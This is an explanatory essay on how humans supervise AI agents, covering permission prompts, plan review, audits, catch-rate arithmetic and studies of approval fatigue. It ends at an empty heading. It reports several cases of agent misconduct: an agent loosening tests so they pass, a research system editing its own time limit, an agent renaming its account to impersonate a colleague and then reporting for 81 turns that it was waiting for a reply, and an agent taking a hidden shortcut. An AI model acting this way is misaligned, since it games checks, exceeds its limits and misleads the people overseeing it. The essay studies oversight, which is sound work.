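# Human Supervision of AI Systems: Co-Piloting, Review and Audit After the Fact

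## What supervising an AI system involves

Human supervision of an AI system means that a person monitors what the system does and intervenes when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define the purpose of supervision as reducing risk, so it is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Supervision has become harder with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools and acting on real files, accounts or websites. A person can read a chatbot's answer before deciding whether to use it, but an agent may have deleted a file before anyone has read its output.

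Companies that deploy agents usually promise that a person stays in charge, and some laws require it for high-risk uses. That person, the supervisor, is responsible for noticing and stopping the system's faults. Gaube and colleagues want organisations to appoint and train supervisors deliberately. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that in practice the job tends to fall to whoever is using the agent. That person wants the task finished but also has to guard against faults in how the agent does it. Most measurements of how well people supervise agents come from software development, where agents are used most.

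### One task and the places to step in

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" to a coding agent. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program still does what it should. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, uses this request as an example. The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. Even this routine job can go wrong in ways that matter. For instance, the agent might loosen a test until it passes instead of fixing the bug.

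A supervisor can step in before any work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent reads files and proposes changes but normally cannot edit the source until she approves the plan. She can also set limits in advance. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs by default in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it has no network access there and can usually write only inside the project folder.

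The supervisor can interrupt the agent while it works. In Claude Code, pressing the Escape key cancels whatever is running. A typed correction lets the tool calls already under way finish, and the agent reads it only then. This is part of co-piloting, in which a person and a system work on the same task together and the person plans, steers and corrects as the work proceeds.

She can also require action approval, where the agent asks permission before a single step, such as running a command, and a person allows or refuses it. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In its standard setting, Codex asks only when a step would go outside the sandbox. But recent versions of Claude Code in a terminal ask few such questions by default, because they now start in an automatic mode in which Anthropic has a second model review actions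 in the programmer's place.

People also supervise an AI system by reviewing its finished output. Programmers usually read it as a diff, a display of the lines that a change removes and adds. Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* describes a bar in the company's code editor that lists every file the agent touched and lets the programmer accept or undo the edits piece by piece. In a team, the work normally becomes a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that is submitted for review before it is merged. In line-by-line review, a person reads all of the system's output before anyone uses it. A model can also take a person's place as reviewer. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an approval from the company's AI reviewer can count toward the number a project requires, but only if the project has turned this on.

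Once an AI system's work has been released, the remaining option is an after-the-fact audit, in which a person examines the work or its records, usually a sample. For an agent, the most important record is the action trace, which lists the steps it took, with its tool calls and stated reasons. Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. Codex can send similar logs to a company's own collector, but OpenAI leaves that export off by default, so a team has to turn it on before the work it wants to audit begins. People also audit AI systems outside coding. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who review records of students' conversations with an AI system and comment on its answers.

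### In the loop and on the loop

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for nearly all of these arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three separate traditions (aviation, autonomous weapons, and machine learning, where people label data for a model), which partly explains its loose meaning. A more useful way to sort the arrangements is by what happens if the person does nothing.

A system with a human in the loop cannot proceed past certain points until a person acts, while one with a human on the loop proceeds by itself as a person watches and may intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch, and insist that the two differ in kind. Older scales of automation place a computer that acts once a human approves next to one that gives the human a few seconds to object, although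 only the second will act if the human does not respond.

By this test, the programmer's session contains both gates and a switch. An approval prompt is a gate, and so is a required sign-off on a pull request, however routine it has become. The Escape key is a switch. The question of whether an agent "has a human in the loop" therefore needs a separate answer for each kind of step. Gates are safer when the supervisor is absent, because the work waits for her, but they give no protection if she is present and clicks "yes" without reading.

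Baum and Laux conclude from this that oversight proper always belongs on the loop, which many people will find odd. On their account, someone whose click the process needs is part of the process, and an overseer has to stand outside it, prepared and able to intervene. They allow that one person can hold both roles, and treat the conflict between the roles as a problem for designers. They are right about preparation, but the overseer's position matters less in practice, because a supervisor who approves actions and one who can step in to stop them can both catch a fault or let it through.

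Baum and Laux's account of timing is more useful. An intervention is in time if it comes before the output takes effect, however many hours have passed. If a team holds an agent's changes until Friday, checking the batch before release is in time, whereas reading an email ten minutes after the agent sent it to a customer is too late. Baum and Laux also count a late check as correction, but of the system's future behaviour, since the team can change a setting, tighten a rule or stop using the agent for such work. They classify limits fixed beforehand, such as the sandbox, separately because the person setting them decides which actions are possible rather than judging individual actions.

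Another common scheme adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the tradeoffs between these kinds of supervision. Approving each decision gives the tightest control but is the slowest. Watching for exceptions saves time but depends on vigilance. Reviewing results in bulk handles large volumes but reveals harm to individuals late. The same work calls approving every action "impossible by construction" for an agent on a long task. That is too strong for a six-step repair, where a patient person could approve each step, but plausible for a task with hundreds of steps.

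### What makes supervision more than a formality

A person in any of these positions may still be unable to do anything useful. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the supervisor can change the outcome. Watching alone doesn't give her that power, and neither do what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that routinely ignores her objections. Real power can also be narrower than it looks, so a supervisor who plans to undo mistakes later should know which ones she can undo. Claude Code, for example, copies each file before editing it so that the programmer can restore it, but Anthropic warns that this covers only file changes,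 not effects on databases, outside services or live deployments. According to Anthropic's glossary, rewinding also generally leaves in place any changes the agent made to a file through a shell command, unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation.

Epistemic access means that she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. In the example, the agent has loosened a test and every test now passes, so she sees the result she hoped for. To find the fault, she needs to see the diff and remember what the test was for. Gaube and colleagues break this condition into parts that can fail separately. The information has to be available, she has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. If the loosened test appears on line 900 of a diff, the information is available, but she may well not notice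 it.

Self-control, as Sterz and colleagues use the term, covers her hold on her own attention and conduct. She must be able to choose a course of action and follow through. Lack of sleep can take this away, and so can the job itself: if overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, the supervision fails, and telling her to concentrate will not repair it. (Bainbridge's argument of 1983, that automation wears away the skills an operator needs when it fails, concerns the same weakness over a longer span.)

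Fitting intentions means that the supervisor wants to reduce the risk and gives it due weight against other interests. Malice would violate this, but conflicts of role are surely more common. The programmer, for example, wants the tests to pass before she goes home. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and correct the unfairness of the system that ranks them. They also note that accountability can discourage intervention, because a supervisor who must write a report and justify her decision whenever she overrides the system may let a doubtful output stand. Interface designers cannot give her good intentions, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that they can make them more likely by making the work motivating.

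On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. So if a company names someone as the responsible human but denies her the time or information to do the job, she can't supervise effectively, and it would be unfair to blame her for the outcome.

The four conditions rely heavily on vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues reply that the vagueness is deliberate, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different things from their supervisors, and that effectiveness comes in degrees. That is fair, but it also means that nobody can tell from the conditions whether a given arrangement stops a tenth of the faults or nine tenths without counting them.

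### Counting the faults stopped

Four quantities do most of the work.

- **Coverage** is the share of the system's work that a person looks at.
- **Catch rate** is the share of the faults put before a supervisor that the supervisor notices and stops. "Stops" here means that she refuses the item or raises the alarm; whether this has any effect is a separate matter.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of harmless items that a supervisor or an automated check wrongly stops.
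- **Base rate** is the share of all items that are faulty.

Catch rate and false-alarm rate should be considered together, because a person who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless as a supervisor. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among many harmless things and has to decide when there are enough signs.

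A rough formula then gives the result of an arrangement:

*share of faults stopped = coverage × catch rate × share of catches that come in time and that somebody acts on*

In a hypothetical case, an agent produces 1,000 changes in a month, and 20 of them are faulty, a base rate of 2%. One supervisor reads every change quickly and catches 15% of the faults. Another reads a random fifth of the changes carefully and catches 60% of the faults in that sample. In this example, both wrongly stop 5% of the harmless changes they read, and every catch comes in time and leads to action.

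| | Reads everything | Reads one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Changes read | 1,000 | 200 |
| Faults among them | 20 | 4 |
| Faults stopped, on average | 3 | 2.4 |
| Share of all faults stopped | 15% | 12% |
| Harmless changes wrongly stopped | 49 | about 10 |

The careful reader stops nearly as many faults as the supervisor who reads everything, with a fifth of the reading. But careful reading is slow, and if she spends five times as long on each change, the two work the same hours. Her catch rate is four times as high, so she stops more faults per hour as long as she spends less than four times as long on each change. Because the base rate is so low, the supervisor who reads everything also stops about 16 harmless changes for every faulty one. Her colleagues may start to ignore her, which would lower the last term of the formula.

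That last term also lowers the figure for audits. If the careful reader works after release and half of her catches come too late, her 12% falls to 6%. The formula somewhat undervalues audits because it leaves out what the team learns from late catches about next month's faults.

This holds only if the sample is random. If she chooses which changes to read, the share of all faults that fall in her sample has to replace coverage in the formula. If she picks the changes that look risky, and her fifth contains half of all the faults, she stops 30% of them (half times 60%). If she picks the short ones because they are easy, and they contain only one fault in twenty, she stops 3%. The three terms also affect one another. A supervisor who goes from reading a fifth of the changes to reading all of them in the same working day will not keep her 60%. A single catch rate also combines faults that anybody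 would spot with faults that hardly anyone would.

Teams can put several checks in a row, and the gain depends on whether the checks miss different faults. If one person reads everything and catches 15% of the faults, and a second, independent person then reads a random fifth and catches 60% of the faults in it, together they stop about 25% of all faults, provided they catch them in time. The figure is lower if the second reader tends to overlook what the first overlooked. A GitHub rule makes some sense for this reason. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, where a project requires approvals, the person who asked the agent for a pull request cannot supply one of them, so somebody else has to review it.

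## Co-piloting: planning with an agent and steering it as it works

A person who co-pilots can deal with faults earlier than a reviewer, who sees them only after the agent has made them. The co-pilot can prevent a fault through planning before work starts, or stop the agent a few steps after it goes wrong. The chance to act early makes co-piloting attractive, but its benefit is hard to measure because nobody can count the faults that a good plan prevented. Most of the evidence therefore covers how people work with agents, and much less of it shows whether co-piloting improves the work.

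The most detailed account comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which reports hour-long interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's run. The researchers deliberately recruited heavy users. All 17 used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. This was unplanned, but confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The account therefore relies on people with generous budgets and early access to tools describing their own habits.

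### Before the agent starts

The programmer first decides what the agent is allowed to do, using a settings page and often a file of standing instructions that the agent reads before each job. She can bar the agent from certain folders or commands, cap its computing time, or tell it which code libraries to avoid. One developer in the interviews kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another called the instruction file the most important asset. Others did not change the settings. Several developers felt that they had little control over how the agent worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to a habit of relying on the prompt, the request typed for a single job, instead of standing instructions.

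Settings constrain an agent more reliably than instructions do, but only if the agent cannot change them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, separates configuration, which sets boundaries, from guidance, which tells the agent how to work within them. An agent can misread guidance or stop following it partway through a task. It may also try to change a boundary, as Passi and Singh illustrate with Sakana AI's tests of its AI Scientist, a system introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments overran their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have shortened the experiments.

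Once the limits are in place, the person and the agent can draft a plan together. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name for agents that browse the web and run code. The lead agent asks a question if the request seems unclear, then shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and nothing runs until she accepts the plan. For example, if she wants a charger for her Surface laptop, the agent might plan to look on Amazon. If she knows that only Microsoft's own site sells it officially, she can correct that step and avoid a wasted search.

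Mozannar and colleagues chose plain sentences over program code for plans because people find them easier to understand, and accepted a loss of flexibility. Plain sentences also leave out details. In the earlier example of the failing tests, a plan might include the harmless-sounding step "update the tests where necessary", which would cover both a proper repair and loosening a test until it passes. A plan lets the supervisor catch a wrong approach, but many faults only arise when the agent carries it out.

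Wrong approaches are common enough that the developers in the interviews put a lot of work into this stage. One learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part, then hours later decide the same matter differently somewhere else. Developers therefore settled the structure of a program and the flow of its data in advance. Some wrote a series of documents, from product requirements through a technical specification to a list of tasks, before the agent produced any code. Another wrote the central piece of code himself and gave it to the agent when it kept misunderstanding what he wanted. They did this mainly because changing a design takes less work than changing finished code.

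They found it difficult to judge how much to spell out. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may simply add T as another stop on the route, when a good programmer would see that the program needs a setting for how long the break lasts. People often cannot tell beforehand which obvious details they must state, and if they state them all, they might as well do the job themselves.

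Scientists also struggle to decide how much detail to give an agent. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The team argued over whether to use "minimal" prompts, which give the goal, the data and the desired output, or "maximal" ones, which add intermediate steps, file conventions and helper code. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could give away the solution, leaving the agent merely to assemble what the scientists had already worked out. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt made the run more expensive. Giving away the solution is a problem when testing an agent, but a scientist using one for research has no reason to avoid helping it. She does have to write the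 long prompt, though, and Passi and Singh conclude that spelling out every detail defeats the purpose of delegating.

Splitting the task gets around this, because the person can make some decisions after seeing early results. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for scientific researchers that puts the plan in a shared document. The researcher can edit, add or rerun steps and assign each one to herself or to the agent. If a literature search misses a paper, she can add it to the results before the next step uses them, and she can rewrite the rest of the plan based on the results. The developers did something similar by hand, splitting jobs into pieces that touched few files and could be tested separately. This left the agent fewer decisions to make and made each result quicker to check.

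Planning can also make people less careful later. Some of the same developers treated the agreed plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done.

### Watching, interrupting and restarting

While Magentic-UI works, the user sees a running account of its actions beside a live view of the browser it controls. An animation previews each click, finished steps collapse, and a bar shows progress through the plan. One screen therefore holds most of what a user needs to supervise continuously.

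The developers in the interviews hardly ever supervised in this way. Most never set out to read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who looked at logs glanced over them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because planning leaves small, well-defined jobs that finish quickly, so people wait and check the result. They admit that developers might supervise longer tasks differently. The developers did notice indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One had found that after half an hour or an hour the agent began doing things he had not asked for, so he treated elapsed time as a warning.

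People don't read along because agents write so much. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, the team of five agents that Magentic-UI builds on, which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to produce two city names. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

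Yet signs of an error often appear in the record before a run fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs, mostly of agent teams answering research questions. Anthropic's model Claude traced each failure to its origin under a written protocol. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and it typically took another 67% of the run to show in the outcome. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A person reading along might have acted. These figures rest on a model's annotations. They also cover only failed runs, so they cannot show how often a person would stop a sound run by mistake.

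Wang and colleagues describe a case that shows how little an occasional glance may reveal. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the office chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who looked in at almost any moment would have seen an agent waiting for a colleague to answer, which is normal, so she would have had to see the renaming to notice the problem.

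Instead of reading everything, a supervisor can check a signal that would look wrong if the work had gone wrong. The lead researcher in the biology laboratory, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, did this when an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they don't, he knows that something earlier is wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but it would miss a fault that Ryo described. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

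A correct-looking result can be just as misleading. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds of each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted error. The team examined runs afterwards instead of watching them live, and discovered the shortcut only by going back over the procedure. They would probably have noticed sooner if the agent had been required to submit a table with a row for each fly before continuing. This is another reason to split tasks at the points where a shortcut would show.

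When a supervisor notices something, she can interrupt. Magentic-UI lets her pause the agent, take over its browser, for instance to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand control back. The agent can also interrupt her, but Mozannar and colleagues told it to do so only for clarification or help, and only after the other agents had failed. They chose this rule by trying the system out, because no data exist on when best to interrupt someone.

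Correcting an agent mid-run did not always work for the developers. One said that an agent given the right information halfway through "doesn't get back on track", so he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues name only one other participant who found such corrections unreliable. Two out of 17 participants is too few to estimate how often corrections fail. Few of the group can have had much practice at correcting an agent, because most rarely watched one work.

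The failed runs suggest why restarting with a new prompt might work better. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Rewriting the prompt changes the plan, which rewinding the session may not do. Restarting wastes the work done so far, which can be most of the run because symptoms tend to appear late. It also leaves outside effects in place. In the simulated company, the renamed account would have kept its new name.

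### How supervision changes with experience

Interviews with 17 people cannot show how common any of this is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a far larger set of records from Claude Code, covering people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it; the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.)

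Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of method. New users check each action at the approval prompt and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs redirecting. If so, their supervision has become better targeted. But the same increases could occur if supervision had lapsed. People might tire of the prompts, switch them off, turn to other work, and interrupt when they return to find the agent stuck.

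The reasons for interrupting fit both accounts. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% applies equally to new and experienced users, new users step in to inform or correct the agent in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 3%. There are still many turns in which nobody intervenes, and Anthropic does not report how many of those contained faults.

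A higher interruption rate per turn need not mean closer attention either. A user with a 1% chance of stopping the agent at each action will interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and about 9% of turns with nine or ten actions, though she is equally watchful in both. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks and that the product's defaults at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The veterans may also have differed from other newcomers from the start, since reaching 750 sessions between September and the study's publication in February required an average of about five a day.

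To tell whether experienced users aim their supervision better or have let it lapse, researchers would need to know which turns contained faults. They could plant faults or use changes that a programmer later reversed. Refusals at the approval prompt and interruptions should both count as stopping a turn, because users who switch the prompts off can no longer refuse. If aim improves with experience, veterans should stop a larger share of faulty turns than newcomers do, and stop them sooner after the fault enters. If supervision has lapsed, veterans should interrupt more often overall but let more faults through. A company could also randomly assign new users to start with or without the prompts and compare how many faults survive, so that differences between people and tasks don't bias the result.

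Until somebody publishes such figures, the records rule out only a general lapse in supervision, since people who never look at the agent cannot interrupt it more. An average of 9% could still combine a few users who interrupt constantly with many who hardly ever do. The interviews give some reason to doubt Anthropic's description of "active monitoring" by experienced users, because those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they rarely monitored. Supervision also seems to be less common on harder tasks. Among businesses that connect their own software directly to Anthropic's models, Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, since Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when nobody was.

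Anyone repeating the study now would also get different numbers because the automatic mode described earlier has become the default on the main individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August. In February, a session without prompts usually meant that the user had chosen to remove them, but now it may mean only that the user never opened the settings. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, fewer than two sessions each on average, so it is poorly suited to tracking how one person's habits change.

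These records all come mainly from programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift away from approving each action to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Stops that companies build in

A programmer can choose how closely to watch an agent, but in many company systems the builders have already decided when a person steps in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or in pilot trials, most commonly in finance, technology and corporate services. Of the 60 builders who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten at most (elsewhere the paper has "fewer than 10") and 47% said fewer than five.

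In one respect, this is much tighter supervision than the Claude Code records suggest. In 16 of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, the builders had set the sequence of work beforehand. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. Only one system left its agent free to explore, and it ran in a sandbox with rigorous automated testing. The builders accepted less capable agents so that they could control them.

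But the number of steps between stops does not show how carefully a person checks the work at each stop. The survey would record a close examination and a glance followed by a button press in the same way. There may also be no one watching between stops. Fifteen of the 20 systems can run without a user waiting for the answer, and some process requests in overnight batches. The stops in these systems are gates, in the sense used earlier, with little co-piloting between them.

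The sample is also small and far from random. Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks, a course and industry events, and they warn against treating their percentages as fixed measures of how common a practice is. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 points on the 68% figure. They collected the answers between July and October 2025, and builders may well have lengthened the runs since.

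### Do the person and the agent together beat the better of the two?

Supervision takes effort, and research from before the spread of agents suggests that a person and an AI system working together did not, on average, do better than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two combined.

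Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. People working with AI did better than people working alone, with a *g* of 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The AI helped people, but in the average experiment it would have been better to use only the stronger of the two.

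The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

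Simple arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right by itself, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person puts right, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Then

*accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × c − a × f*

and the person improves the result only if *c* / *f* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 73% of the time, she must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a correct answer. If it is right 95% of the time, she must be 19 times as likely. So the better the system becomes, the more selective its supervisor has to be, and a person who changes things on a vague suspicion will soon do more harm than good.

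It is unclear how far this applies to agents. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. Co-piloting is closer to the roughly 10% of comparisons in which people created something, such as a text or an image. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons the gain could be due to chance. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the person and others to the AI in advance, as Cocoa does. Their average effect was also positive but equally inconclusive.

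Most trials of shared-control agents since then have addressed other questions. Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers use both Cocoa and a strong chat-based assistant, and found that Cocoa made the agent easier to steer without being harder to use. Seven researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps between themselves and the agent. These results support one interface over another, but they do not show that researchers did better research with the agent than they would have done alone.

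Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, using language models to simulate the users. Such a test can show whether an agent makes use of the help it gets, but not whether a tired person with other work to do would notice that the agent needed help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once, some of which tended to produce errors. The researchers recorded whether person and agent together got each task right, but the study was an exploratory look at how people check an agent's work, and all the participants used the same system.

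Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment by He and others that separated planning from execution. Involving the user during execution significantly improved the agent's performance but also imposed a high mental load. This result supports steering only in comparison with the agent working alone. None of these designs compares the pair with both an unaided person and an unaided agent, as Vaccaro and colleagues required, so the question remains open for agents.

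Average accuracy is also not quite the right test for a supervisor, because a clumsy sentence and a deleted database each count as one error. Someone who makes an agent's routine work slightly worse but reliably prevents rare disasters would score badly in such an experiment and still be worth having. To find out whether people who co-pilot prevent these disasters, researchers would have to weight errors by the harm they cause.

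## Approving an agent's actions, one by one or only the risky ones

Action approval is meant to prevent rare disasters that an average score does not show. When Anthropic added an automatic mode to Claude Code in March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By August, Anthropic had concluded that people answered these requests so badly that a model should answer most of them. The evidence for that conclusion includes a large experiment on action approval, though it comes from a company with an interest in the outcome.

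### What a permission prompt shows

In the earlier example, the programmer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests. In Manual mode, the agent stops before running them and shows a prompt like one in Anthropic's documentation. The prompt has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command "npm test", and a question asking whether to proceed. The programmer can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands that start the same way, approve it and switch to automatic mode, or refuse. The second and third answers reduce the number of questions she will face later. She can attach a comment to the first or last answer. If she refuses with a comment, the agent treats it as her reason and continues the job, but a refusal without a comment normally stops the agent.

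The prompt shows what the agent is about to run but little about the effects. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak's account of a similar feature in the code editor Cursor, points out that a command such as "python script.py" may be safe or unsafe depending on what is in the file. The programmer has to read the file to find out. The prompt also doesn't show her whether the database named in a command is a test copy or the one that customers use. The agent writes the description, so if it has mistaken a shared database for a test copy, the description will probably contain the same mistake. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the prompt gives her causal power but very limited epistemic access.

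A programmer who tires of the prompts can get rid of them in several ways. If she chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to every later session in that project. She can also write broader rules herself, or choose a mode that accepts all ordinary file edits in the project folder. A bypass mode removes almost every prompt, but Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent cannot do damage.

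Many people use these options. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June, 49.5% of people active in the command-line version had written their own rule to allow some shell commands. Some 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. Nearly everyone who writes a rule writes one this broad if these percentages are shares of all users, but only about half do if they are shares of rule-writers. In a session without prompts, this form of supervision covers none of the agent's actions, however good the person is at judging requests.

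### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users who still see the prompts approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's August figures. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be right, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because most requests are harmless and a careful supervisor would approve those too.

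Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of requests. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 in every 1,000, and at least 29 of those are harmless. The other may or may not be the dangerous one. Catching every dangerous request instead of none would lower the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so the approval rate can't show how many they catch.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and suggests that they examine plans more closely. They may well do so, since a plan comes before the work starts, while prompts can arrive by the dozen during it. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users request changes to it by choosing "No, keep planning", so many of these rejections may be ordinary revisions with no danger involved. The gap between 39% and 3% shows that users are willing to say no, but it is weak evidence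 that they overlook dangerous commands.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

In normal use nobody knows for certain which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic planted dangerous requests in an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The displayed command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

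The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, since attention tends to slip in repetitive work. But fatigue explains only part of the poor result, because even people who had seen few prompts let through about five in six dangerous commands. The decline may also partly reflect who was still answering, as testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment for the planted command at random, or how many testers saw it that late.

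Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people had approved and allowed 6 that people refused. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person gains about half a percentage point. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. If people and the check had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to catch too, which makes a person less useful as a second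 reviewer.

The result also depends on who makes the final decision. Suppose the check only referred suspicious commands to a person, who decided whether to block them. If people answered as these testers did, this would stop only the 137 commands (13.0%) that the check flagged and the testers also recognised. A warning from the check might make people more careful, but the experiment did not test prompts with warnings.

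### How far to trust the result

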